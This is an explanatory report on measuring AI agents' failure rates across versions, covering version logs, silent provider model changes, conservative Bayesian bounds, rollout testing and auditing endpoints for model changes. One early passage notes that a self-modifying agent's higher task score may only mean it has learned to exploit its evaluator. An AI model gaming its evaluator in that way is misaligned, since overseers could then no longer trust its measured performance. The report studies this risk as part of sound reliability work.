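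Pan and colleagues describe a small laboratory experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained an image classifier while attacking it with manipulated pictures. Reliability growth models tracked the misclassifications better when they included the learning rate and the mix and strength of the attacks. Accuracy could fall and then recover during the retraining, which a model of steady growth would have missed. But the researchers controlled the learning rate and the attacks and knew their exact values. A deployer has no such values to enter into a growth model when a provider changes the AI model without notice.

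Pan and colleagues would apply the same method to agents that modify themselves. Each change an agent keeps would count as a repair with its own version number, and engineers would compare failures before and after it. They also want each of these changes tested independently, because a higher task score may only mean that the agent has learned to exploit its evaluator.

All of this depends on records that are not yet publicly available. The disengagement files contain dates and mileage but, as Hong and colleagues point out, no covariates such as driving speed, road type or vehicle model. DR-AIR has no data on language-model agents. Estimating how a change affected an agent's failure rate requires a log of which configuration handled each task, including the tasks that went well.

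## What must be recorded to count failures version by version?

A version record is a log of which configuration handled each task. The simplest form has one row per task, so that someone can group the rows by version and calculate each version's failure rate.

Pan and colleagues want the log to link each task to the documents the agent retrieved, the tools it called, the permissions it used, any human intervention and the severity of any failure. The table lists the corresponding fields and who can fill in each one.

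| Field | What to record | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact name requested and the name returned | Deployer, though only the provider knows whether the name still refers to the same model |
| Serving fingerprint | A code that changes with the provider's weights or infrastructure | Provider only |
| Reasoning settings | Effort level, service tier and defaults | Deployer for its own choices, provider for hidden defaults |
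| System prompt and tool definitions | A hash of each, with the full text stored separately | Deployer |
| Software build | Version of the agent's code and libraries | Deployer, or the provider if it hosts the agent |
| Services behind the tools | Version number or release date | Neither, unless the outside company discloses it |
| Memory | A copy or hash of the agent's notes when the task starts | Deployer, if it stores the memory |
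| Data sources | A hash of each document the agent read | Deployer for those documents, neither for the rest of a live website |
| Exposure | Every task, with its type, time and number of tool calls | Deployer |
| Failures | Severity, and the definition and judge applied | Deployer, sometimes weeks later |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Changing one character of a prompt gives a different hash, so two rows with the same hash almost certainly used the same prompt. According to OpenAI's *Chat*, a deployer can attach up to 16 labels to a response, enough for several hashes. The service tier that handles a request can also differ from the one requested, so the deployer should copy the actual tier from the reply.

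A failure counts against the version that handled the task, even if another version is running when someone reports it. If an agent changes every three weeks and a customer reports a wrong refund after a month, the version that issued the refund has been replaced at least once. Late reports also make the newest version look more reliable than it is, because some of its failures have not been reported yet.

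The records must also identify the version of any language model that decides which tasks failed, because an unannounced change to that model can change the measured failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Pan and colleagues want every incident rate tied to a versioned description of how it was measured.

### What providers promise

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and any update gets a new ID. This now applies to names without a date too, such as claude-sonnet-4-6. For some earlier models, the undated name was an alias, which Anthropic could point to a newer snapshot. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, still has aliases that Anthropic updates, so a deployer should record the full model name.

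The promise covers the weights and configuration but not the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which uses the model's probabilities to choose words. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. A routing error like the one in August 2025 could therefore happen again without breaking the promise.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model", but the only snapshot it lists is the undated name gpt-6-astra, so the deployer has no date to record. OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug that had degraded how both models understood images. It kept the models' names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A record that holds only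 the model name would not separate tasks run before the fix from those run after it.

OpenAI (2023) described a fingerprint that identified the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings behind a reply. The fingerprint also changed when the deployer altered its own request settings, so a new one did not always mean that OpenAI had changed something. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated in Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for developers. GPT-6 Astra can't call tools through that interface, so the field doesn't help most agents built on that model.

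Google has said that its stable models "usually don't change", and gave gemini-3.5-flash as the example. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated that model and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. It also rerouted requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which was less than two months old, to gemini-3.8-flash. A deployer who missed the notice would keep logging the old model's name even though a different model was handling the requests.

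Other services return an error instead. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests for a retired model fail on Anthropic's own interface, and Google says they typically fail on Google Cloud. An error is more disruptive on the day, but it is better for the record because it is hard to overlook.

Retirement also limits how much evidence developers can collect about any version. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for general models, three months for specialised ones and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days, though some cloud partners set their own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's ID. An agent that handled 200 tasks a week for that year, with no other change, would have completed about 10,400 tasks. Even with no failures, that supports an upper bound on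 the failure rate of only about 1 in 3,500.

Deployers are also losing some settings they used to control and record. Anthropic removed the parameters that adjust a model's randomness from the latest version of its interface, and OpenAI does not accept custom values for them in GPT-6 Astra. Deployers who rent the whole agent control even less. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI's hosted agent service began condensing an agent's long working history in the background by default. The same update lets deployers replace an agent's tools mid-session, so a single task can span two configurations. The log should therefore record the configuration at each model call.

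### A ledger of six versions

The hypothetical ledger below covers an agent that has completed 12,000 tasks across six versions, with no severe failures. Its bounds come from the rule of three.

| Version | Tasks | Ordinary failures | Severe failures | Bound on severe failures, this version alone | Bound if all versions so far count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 60 | 0 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 670 |
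| 2 | 2,000 | 26 | 0 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 46 | 0 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 28 | 0 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 40 | 0 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 40 | 0 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 4,000 |

The pooled bound of 1 in 4,000 applies to version 6 only if all six versions had the same severe failure rate. Without a reason to carry over the older evidence, a customer who sends the agent a task today can rely only on the weaker bound of about 1 in 670.

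Suppose the provider silently changed the model after the first 1,500 tasks of version 6. The current configuration has completed only 500 tasks, which support a bound of 1 in 167, but the ledger still shows 1 in 670. Because no row contains a severe failure, no calculation on that column could reveal the mistake.

Counts of ordinary failures can mislead just as badly. Suppose the agent failed 15 of the 1,500 tasks before the change and 25 of the 500 after it. Its failure rate rose from 1% to 5%, but the row for version 6 shows 40 failures in 2,000 tasks, the same as version 5, so anyone comparing the rows would conclude that nothing had changed. Splitting version 6 by week would reveal the jump, but the deployer would have no entry to explain it and might blame a prompt edit from the same week. Hardware or cryptographic proof of which model ran could partly solve this problem. Without it,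 the model field is only as reliable as the provider's announcements.

### What counts as a new version?

The strictest rule would start a new version whenever any hash changes. For an agent that writes notes to its memory after every task, each version would then last for one task. A single success supports an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, which is too high to be useful. The loosest rule would start a new version only when the model name changes. An agent that can issue refunds could then be counted as the same version as an earlier one that could only look up orders.

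A better approach is to record every change and group the changes into versions later. An analyst can merge two versions but cannot separate them if nobody logged the change between them. The deployer should still write down the grouping rule in advance, because otherwise it can pick the rule that makes the agent look most reliable. For example, after a severe failure it could edit a line of the prompt, declare a new version and restart the failure count at zero.

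Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, applies established practice from ordinary software to AI agents. Each prompt, tool or model setting gets its own numbered revisions, which nobody can alter, and a baseline fixes the set of revisions that make up the whole agent. The scheme also maps which parts depend on which, so an engineer can see what a change might affect. She compared five commercial platforms for managing language-model applications and found that all track prompt versions, but none has a built-in way to fix a baseline for the whole configuration.

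She tested the scheme by translating configurations from three agent frameworks into a common format, and the translation kept the information needed to manage changes. This is evidence that one record format can cover different kinds of agent, but it doesn't show that the format leads to better estimates of failure rates.

A deployer could apply her distinction between the intended configuration and a particular run to memory, by giving a version number to the rules for what the agent may remember and logging the memory's contents with each task. Prompt edits are harder to classify, because two prompts with the same meaning can give very different accuracy. A deployer who wants to treat an edit as minor should test whether it changes accuracy.

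### Sharing evidence between versions

Hierarchical pooling is a statistical compromise between giving each version a separate count and adding all the counts together. It assumes that the versions' failure rates differ but cluster around a common average, and it pulls each version's estimate towards that average. The pull is strong when a version has little data and weak when it has a lot. In a common form of the method, a version with x failures in n tasks gets the estimate

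(x + Kμ) / (n + K),

where μ is the average failure rate of the earlier versions and K is the number of tasks that their history is worth. If K is zero, the new version stands alone. If K is very large, its own data hardly matter.

The history itself gives an estimate of K. If v is the variance of the true failure rates across versions, then

K = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1.

The first five versions in the ledger have an average ordinary failure rate of 2%. Their counts differ by more than chance would explain. Subtracting the chance variation leaves a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points between versions, which makes K about 500.

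Suppose version 6 had instead started with 5 failures in its first 100 tasks. Its raw failure rate would be 5%, while the pooled estimate would be (5 + 10)/(100 + 500), or 2.5%. If it kept failing at 5% through all 2,000 tasks, the pooled estimate would rise to 4.4%.

Five versions are a small sample for estimating K, though. A rough 95% interval for K runs from about 50 to 2,600, so the estimate after those first 100 tasks could be anywhere from 4.0% down to 2.1%. The method also treats the new version as typical of the group. That may be reasonable for a small prompt edit when the earlier versions were also small edits, but it's much less reasonable when the deployer has switched to another company's model.

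Pooling helps least with severe failures. When the count is zero for every version, the data contain almost no information about how much the versions differ, so the choice of K is a matter of judgement.

### Testing before adopting a version

A deployer can also collect evidence about a new version before customers use it. Chishti and colleagues propose that the deployer write a production contract, a set of measurable rules that the model must meet in the deployer's application. The deployer then groups test prompts by type of risk and runs each prompt several times. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and holds the update for review if any group falls short.

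In one example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, follow the format rules every time and commit no security violations. If it misses a target, the deployer can adapt the prompt, revise the workflow or fall back on another model, and then test again. The separate targets matter because a new model can do better on average while failing tasks that the old one completed.

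The evidence for the scheme is thin. Chishti and colleagues ran their 25 prompts by hand through Claude's web interface, which shows no fixed version identifiers, so they could log only the visible model names and times. Authentication and database code was mostly consistent across models, but tasks with structured output varied more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in unrequested objects. So grouping tests by risk can expose problems that an overall score would hide. But they did not test a gate on a live service or estimate how many failures one would prevent.

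They also admit they chose their thresholds by intuition. With few runs, a gate will often pass models it should block and block models it should pass. A model that commits a security violation in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of committing none in five runs. A model that truly passes 97% of database tests would be blocked 46% of the time by a 20-run test that requires a score above 95%, because it would have to pass all 20.

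A gate works only if the deployer decides when to switch. When Google rerouted its Flash models in October, the new model went live for customers without passing through any deployer's gate. Rerunning the tests on a schedule could reveal such a change, but only after it had taken effect.

### Running two versions at once

Comparing this month's version with last month's also compares two different sets of tasks. In a staged rollout, the deployer avoids this by sending a small random share of tasks to the new version, then raises the share if the results are acceptable. Both versions then get the same mix of tasks, and a server fault that affects both will largely cancel out of the comparison. If the agent remembers its users, the deployer should assign whole users to a version, so that neither version uses notes written by the other.

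The early stages catch only gross problems. If an agent handles 200 tasks a week and 5% of them go to the new version, that version handles ten tasks in the first week. A version that fails 20% of the time has an 89% chance of failing at least once in those ten tasks, but one that fails 4% of the time has only a 34% chance.

Distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 1,140 tasks per version, under the usual convention of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the deployer splits tasks equally between the two versions, that takes more than 11 weeks, longer than Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days before retiring a model. A deployer who waits for that notice before starting the comparison could lose the old version before finishing it.

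Parallel running, also called shadow mode, is faster. Both versions attempt every task, but only the old version's actions take effect. The comparison then depends on the tasks where only one version fails. Suppose both fail on 1% of tasks, the old version alone fails on another 1%, and the new version alone fails on another 3%. Their failure rates are again 2% and 4%, but about 780 tasks, or four weeks' work, are now enough.

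A shadow agent can't take real actions, such as issuing a second refund, so the deployer has to simulate the tool's reply. After that, the two versions may face different situations. The test also requires two versions that actually differ. A deployer who compared gemini-3.5-flash with gemini-3.6-flash on the rerouted interface after 8 October would have been comparing the newer model with itself, and would probably have found no difference.

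### Costs and privacy

A shadow test can be inexpensive to run. At OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6 Astra, a task that uses 100,000 input tokens (short pieces of text) and 5,000 output tokens costs $1.25, so 780 extra tasks cost $975. Judging the results may well cost more, since a reviewer who needs five minutes for each of the 1,560 transcripts would take 130 hours.

Privacy limits what a deployer should keep. A full log contains customers' messages, the documents the agent read and whatever it stored about people. Pan and colleagues accept that deployers may protect sensitive content, as long as someone can still reconstruct what happened. Hashing personal data is weak protection, because anyone who has the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches.

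The ledger can hold far less data than an investigator would need. For each task, it needs only the version, the task type, the outcome and perhaps a code linking tasks from the same user, since those tasks are not independent. A deployer can keep these fields and delete the transcripts after a set period. But once the transcripts are gone, nobody can re-score old tasks under a new definition of failure, so tightening the definition means restarting the count.

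## How much of an old version's record can count for a new one?

The six-version ledger gave two bounds on the newest version's rate of severe failures: 1 in 670 if only its own tasks count, and 1 in 4,000 if every earlier task counts too. These two rules are extremes, and regulators have used rules close to both.

IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic and software systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict because a small change can drastically reduce reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant, though less than before the change. The strict rule would exclude nearly all the evidence about an agent that changes every three weeks.

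Other rules require the new system to be at least as good as the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples: the US process for approving medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and the French requirement that changes to railways keep safety "at least equivalent". Neither covers the case where an assessor (whoever must judge the system's reliability) is only fairly sure that the new system is as good. Counting the old system's whole record in that case would ignore the assessor's remaining doubt.

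*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sorts the evidence by type. After an update, the assessor can often keep the task definitions and scoring rules, but needs new evidence about the model's outputs if the update was material. This saves work but does not settle how much the old outputs should count.

Littlewood and colleagues proved that an obvious compromise, using the assessor's beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose version A has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing one task in ten. Version B is identical, except that in the bad case it fails only one task in a hundred. If B then completes 100 tasks without a failure, an assessor who reused the beliefs about A would practically rule out the bad case and expect one failure in about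 3.4 million tasks. But the improvement made the remaining fault harder to find by testing. Even in the bad case, B has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, so the correct figure is about one in 2,600.

### Using the least favourable prior

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend a prior in that much detail, and when failures are rare, those details can determine the conclusion.

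In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this agent fails at most once in 100,000 tasks", instead of a full prior. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the reliability claim after the test results, and reports that confidence. If it is high enough, the assessor can accept the claim without defending any particular prior.

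For a single version with no failures, Zhao and colleagues proved what the worst prior looks like. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most a goal ε, and let p be the larger rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. A version just above p misses the target, but it is more likely to survive the test than any worse version. After n tasks without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

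θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the target p is 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, the goal ε is 1 in 100,000, θ is 90% and the assessor wants 95% confidence. The odds that the agent meets the target start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each clean task multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), or about 1.00099. The agent therefore needs

n = ln(19/9) / 0.0009905 ≈ 755 tasks.

The rule of three would require about 3,000 tasks. The difference comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence. With 10% prior confidence, the method would require about 5,200 tasks, and no amount of testing could justify a claim stricter than ε.

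So the assessor needs good grounds for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For an agent, such a subsystem might be ordinary code that blocks any refund above a limit, whatever the language model outputs. A well-calibrated growth-model forecast could also supply the prior.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. Zhao and colleagues found that the least favourable prior for an expected failure rate gave overoptimistic results when they used it to bound that rate.

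### The two-version theorem

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to the case where version A has completed n_A tasks without failure and its replacement B has completed n_B. The assessor adds a no-worse-than belief φ, their probability that B fails no more often than A. The worst prior now consists of three situations.

| Situation | Prior probability | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
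| Both versions are good | θ + φ − 1 | ε | ε |
| Both just miss the target | 1 − θ | p | p |
| A is superb, but B just misses the target | 1 − φ | p₀, close to zero | p |

Here p₀ is the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible. The likelihood of each situation after both clean records is

- both good: G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)
- both miss: M = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)
- only B misses: W = (1 − φ)(1 − p₀)^(n_A) (1 − p)^(n_B)

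and the confidence that B meets the target is at least G/(G + M + W). If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the guarantee is zero.

Their example uses self-driving cars. The target is the US death rate for human drivers in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the assessor is 90% confident that version A is at least a hundred times safer than the target. After A drives 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that it meets the target. If the assessor is certain that the new version, B, is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, B needs about 19 million death-free miles. At 80% confidence, they report that B needs about 170 million, though recomputing from their formula gives 177 million.

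The last figure is more than twice the testing that A needed, despite A's good record, because confidence in B starts lower. The assessor started with 90% confidence that A met a very strict goal, while B has only an 80% chance of being as good as A. In the worst case, that leaves B a 70% chance of being good. A's clean record also cannot reduce the chance that A is superb and B is not, because A would be expected to have a clean record in that case. An assessor who had separate grounds for 90% confidence in B could ignore A and require only 69 million miles.

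The same calculation works for the agent with a target of 1 in 1,000. Take p₀ as practically zero and suppose A has completed its 755 clean tasks. The chance that a version just missing the target would survive them is 0.999⁷⁵⁵ ≈ 0.470. With φ at 80% and no tasks yet for B,

G = 0.7 × 0.992 ≈ 0.695, M = 0.1 × 0.470 = 0.047 and W = 0.2.

The odds that B meets the target are therefore 0.695 to 0.247, or about 2.81 to 1, and they must reach 19 to 1:

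n_B = ln(19/2.81) / 0.0009905 ≈ 1,930 tasks.

With φ at 99%, G is 0.883 and the other two add up to 0.057, so the odds start at 15.5 to 1 and about 210 tasks are enough. The table gives exact results for more values of φ, along with the number of tasks B would need if A had no record.

| No-worse-than belief | Clean tasks B needs without A's record | Clean tasks B needs with A's 755 | Tasks saved |
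|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 755 | 0 | 755 |
| 99% | 862 | 206 | 656 |
| 95% | 1,222 | 789 | 433 |
| 90% | 1,574 | 1,270 | 304 |
| 80% | 2,118 | 1,929 | 189 |
| 50% | 3,383 | 3,297 | 86 |

At 99%, each old task replaces almost nine-tenths of a new one, and at 80% it replaces a quarter. At 50%, B would need more tasks than the rule of three requires, so the assessor might as well test B from scratch.

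A longer record for A does not solve this. With φ at 80%, B's requirement falls to about 1,760 tasks when A has completed 3,900, then slowly rises as A's record grows. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true". Under the worst prior, a very long clean record is evidence that A is superb, which is exactly when B misses the target. No clean record for A, however long, can clear B without new tests unless the no-worse-than belief is at least about 96%.

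An agent that handles 200 tasks a week can complete 206 in just over a week, but it needs nearly ten weeks to complete 1,929. If its configuration changes every three weeks, B completes only 600 tasks before the next change. That is enough to show B is reliable only if the assessor is at least 96.5% sure that the change to B did no harm.

### Justifying a no-worse-than belief

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for φ. If B is A with some known defects fixed, the assessor can look at how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable. The argument is stronger if B adds an independent safety monitor, because B should then fail unsafely only on tasks where A would have too. Some doubt remains because safety additions occasionally cause failures of their own. By this reasoning, φ should be higher for a new permission check on an agent than for a new language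 model.

A model update that improves one skill can damage another. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* (2026) compared 24 candidate updates with matched controls and found that 13 did not improve the skill they targeted. Of the 11 that did, only three also improved both measures of how well the model kept its other abilities. One update gained 2.25 points on database queries but lost about 23 and 19 points on two measures of instruction following. These were experimental candidates, and a company would hopefully reject the worst before release, so the results do not give a value of φ for commercial updates. But they are a good reason not to assume that φ is 99% just because a provider describes an update as an improvement.

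Doubts also add up over successive changes. If an assessor is 97% sure, for each of five changes, that it did not make the agent worse, the probability that the last version is no worse than the first could be as low as 85%.

A deployer who tests several new versions may also get a pass by chance. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which covers robots that improve themselves, warns that selecting among many updates requires statistical control of errors. Suppose a deployer tries five new versions, each with a true failure rate of one in 200 tasks, five times the target rate. Each has a 36% chance of completing 206 tasks without a failure, so there is an 89% chance that at least one passes. If the assessor sees only the record of the version that passed, the calculation will be far too favourable.

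The theorem covers only failure-free records, so it suits severe failures better than everyday mistakes. Even for a single version, Zhao and colleagues' method needed 3.88 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion miles for an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a flat prior.

It also assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for an agent with memory. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds that allow for doubt about independence. According to Salako and Muhammad, Salako and Zhao have shown that even small departures from independence can matter a lot.

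In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They found that if the log records that a failure occurred but not its type, even an attempt to use the data cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic claims. A deployer's log should likewise distinguish a refund that the agent wrongly refused from one that it wrongly paid.

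### Changing the surroundings instead of the system

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao applied the approach to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city (*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*). They assumed that adverse scenarios, such as rain in heavy traffic, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. On that basis, they assumed 90% confidence that the car is no worse in summer than in winter. They also assumed 80% confidence, separately for each season, that it fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000.

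The target was 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report that confidence in meeting the target rose from 84.4% with no winter record to 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 old winter scenarios replaced about 120 new summer ones. Further winter driving raised confidence by less and less, because the assessor's beliefs limit how far the old record can raise it.

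The exchange rate is approximate because the paper omits its proof and its stated assumptions give 82.7%, not 84.4%, for the case with no winter record. The rate is also worse than in the agent example, where 755 old tasks saved 304 new ones at the same 90% belief. This is partly because the assessor already had a separate belief about summer driving, which left less for the winter record to add.

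The car itself did not change, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. The mathematics would be much the same for an update, but φ would need different evidence. Anyone can count rainy days in winter and summer, but there is no comparable count for two language models, especially when the provider discloses neither the training data nor the changes.

A deployer could use the seasonal argument when an agent moves to easier work, such as from disputed refunds to order tracking. The version record would show how the mix of tasks changed. But if the provider changed the model at the same time, the assessor would need a separate argument that the new model was no worse.

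### Reporting a range instead of the worst case

Imprecise probability also starts from a set of priors, but it reports the whole range of answers they produce. Suppose an agent fails 3 tasks out of 10, and the assessor's earlier knowledge counts as one to three failures and one to three successes. The estimated failure rate then lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. With 300 failures in 1,000 tasks, the range shrinks to between 30.0% and 30.2%. A wide range means the answer still depends heavily on the prior.

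*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* applies this idea in a method called HIP-LLM. It divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and then into narrower task types. Results on one type of coding task influence the estimate for another, but not the estimate for reasoning. The method then weights the estimates by the operational profile and gives a range for the whole model's reliability. It can also forecast results over a run of future tasks. The four models in the study had roughly an 80% to 87% chance of completing the next task. At 85%, the chance of completing ten in a row is about 20%.

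The researchers compared HIP-LLM with three simpler Bayesian methods on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 results and the correct operational profile, the simpler methods gave central estimates between 57.5% and 58.0%, and HIP-LLM gave a range from 57.4% to 58.2%. HIP-LLM was not clearly more accurate, but its range showed how much the prior mattered. The results for ten times as much data contain an error, because HIP-LLM's central estimates, around 58%, fall outside its 90% interval of 58.3% to 60.2%.

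HIP-LLM assumes that each task runs in a fresh session and excludes agents that carry memory or tool results from one task to the next. It also assesses one fixed model, but an assessor could adapt its structure by treating successive versions as related task types, much like the pooling of versions in the ledger. In the ledger, the newest version's estimated failure rate could be anywhere from 2.1% to 4.0% because it was uncertain how similar the versions were. An assessor using imprecise probability would report that whole range, while one using conservative Bayesian inference would use the 4.0%.

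### When nobody knows whether there was a change

All of this assumes that the assessor knows when version A ended and version B began. With a silent change, they don't. Nobody can examine a change they haven't heard of, so nobody can directly justify a belief that it did no harm. The no-worse-than belief must therefore also cover the chance that there was a change at all. If q is that chance, and h is the probability that such a change would leave the agent no worse, then

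φ = (1 − q) + qh.

The first term is there because an unchanged agent is certainly no worse than itself.

Version 6 in the ledger has a record of 2,000 tasks with no severe failures. This example assumes that any silent change came after task 1,500, and keeps the earlier target of 1 in 1,000 and 90% prior confidence in 1 in 100,000. Under these assumptions, the record supports very different conclusions depending on how much the first 1,500 tasks count.

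| Chance of a silent change (q) | Chance that it did no harm (h) | No-worse-than belief (φ) | Confidence that the current agent meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not needed | 100% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 95% | 95.0% |
| 30% | 80% | 94% | 94.3% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 83.6% |

An assessor who wrongly assumes that nothing changed would report 98.5% when the evidence supports only 83.6%. The date of the change also matters, because an earlier change would leave more tasks as evidence about the current configuration.

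Any value of h is hard to justify. An assessor could base it on the provider's history of announced updates, but those have usually been through some testing. Silent changes also include accidents, such as Anthropic's routing error and xAI's return to obsolete instructions. A good record for announced updates may therefore lead an assessor to set h too high.

The second row of the table avoids the problem by setting h to zero, which requires no assumption about what a silent change would do. It still reaches 95% because the chance of a change is only 5%. But the assessor needs evidence for that 5%, and a provider's promise not to change a snapshot covers only part of the configuration. The clean record isn't enough evidence either, because severe failures are so rare that a harmful change could easily go 500 tasks without causing one. The assessor would have to test the endpoint itself for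 signs of a change.

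## Can an outsider tell that the model behind an endpoint has changed?

Anyone with an account can look for evidence of silent changes by sending the endpoint the same prompts every day and comparing the replies.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats this question as a two-sample test. The auditor collects a reference set of responses and a second set from the endpoint today, then tests the null hypothesis that both come from the same probability distribution. If the reference came from the same endpoint last month, rejecting that hypothesis means that something has changed since then. If it came from an authentic copy of an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), rejection means that the endpoint does not behave like that copy, and may never have done so. Outsiders have no authentic copy of Claude or GPT, so they usually compare current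 responses from those endpoints with earlier ones.

A good test rarely raises a false alarm and often catches a real change. Statisticians call the second property power. Most of these studies allow a false-alarm rate of 5% and then measure the power.

### Why identical requests get different answers

If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, a single mismatch would prove a change. But models usually choose their words partly at random. For each possible next token i, the model computes a score zᵢ, and the server picks that token with probability

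e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …).

T is the temperature. A lower temperature favours the highest-scoring token more strongly, and at zero the server should always pick that token.

In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero because the tokens' scores fluctuate. A server processes many customers' requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. Batch size can change the order in which a chip adds up numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different total. Chauvin and colleagues say that successive requests may also go to different chips. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

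Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran 100 prompts through commercial endpoints and their own copies of two open models, always choosing the most likely token. The outputs never matched exactly, so an auditor has to compare distributions of answers.

### Comparing whole responses

Gao and colleagues use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They define the similarity of two responses to the same prompt as the number of positions at which both have the same token. The discrepancy is then

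average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within today's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Suppose responses are 50 tokens long. Two responses from the same set have the same token at 12 positions on average, but a reference response and one of today's match at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be about zero if nothing had changed. To judge whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can use a permutation test, which mixes the two sets, splits them at random, recomputes the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

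With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked models and quantized ones, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang disclosed that he co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.)

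The test is much weaker against subtle changes. Commercial endpoints often return plain text, so the auditor has to compare characters instead of tokens. When it compared characters, the test detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues also found that the test did no better than chance when an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model handled only a fifth of requests.

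### Tracking token probabilities

Some endpoints return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. These carry far more information than the one token that the server happened to pick. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. They repeat this several times in each of two periods and compute

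S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|,

where āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in a period and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. For example, if three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 before and −0.7, −1.5 and −3.3 after, S is 0.2. When a reply omits a token, they fill the gap with the lowest value in that reply. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than the usual fluctuation would explain.

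They tested the method's sensitivity on 290 altered models, 58 versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared their method with MMD and with a repeated test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

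| Method | Overall AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| MMD | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

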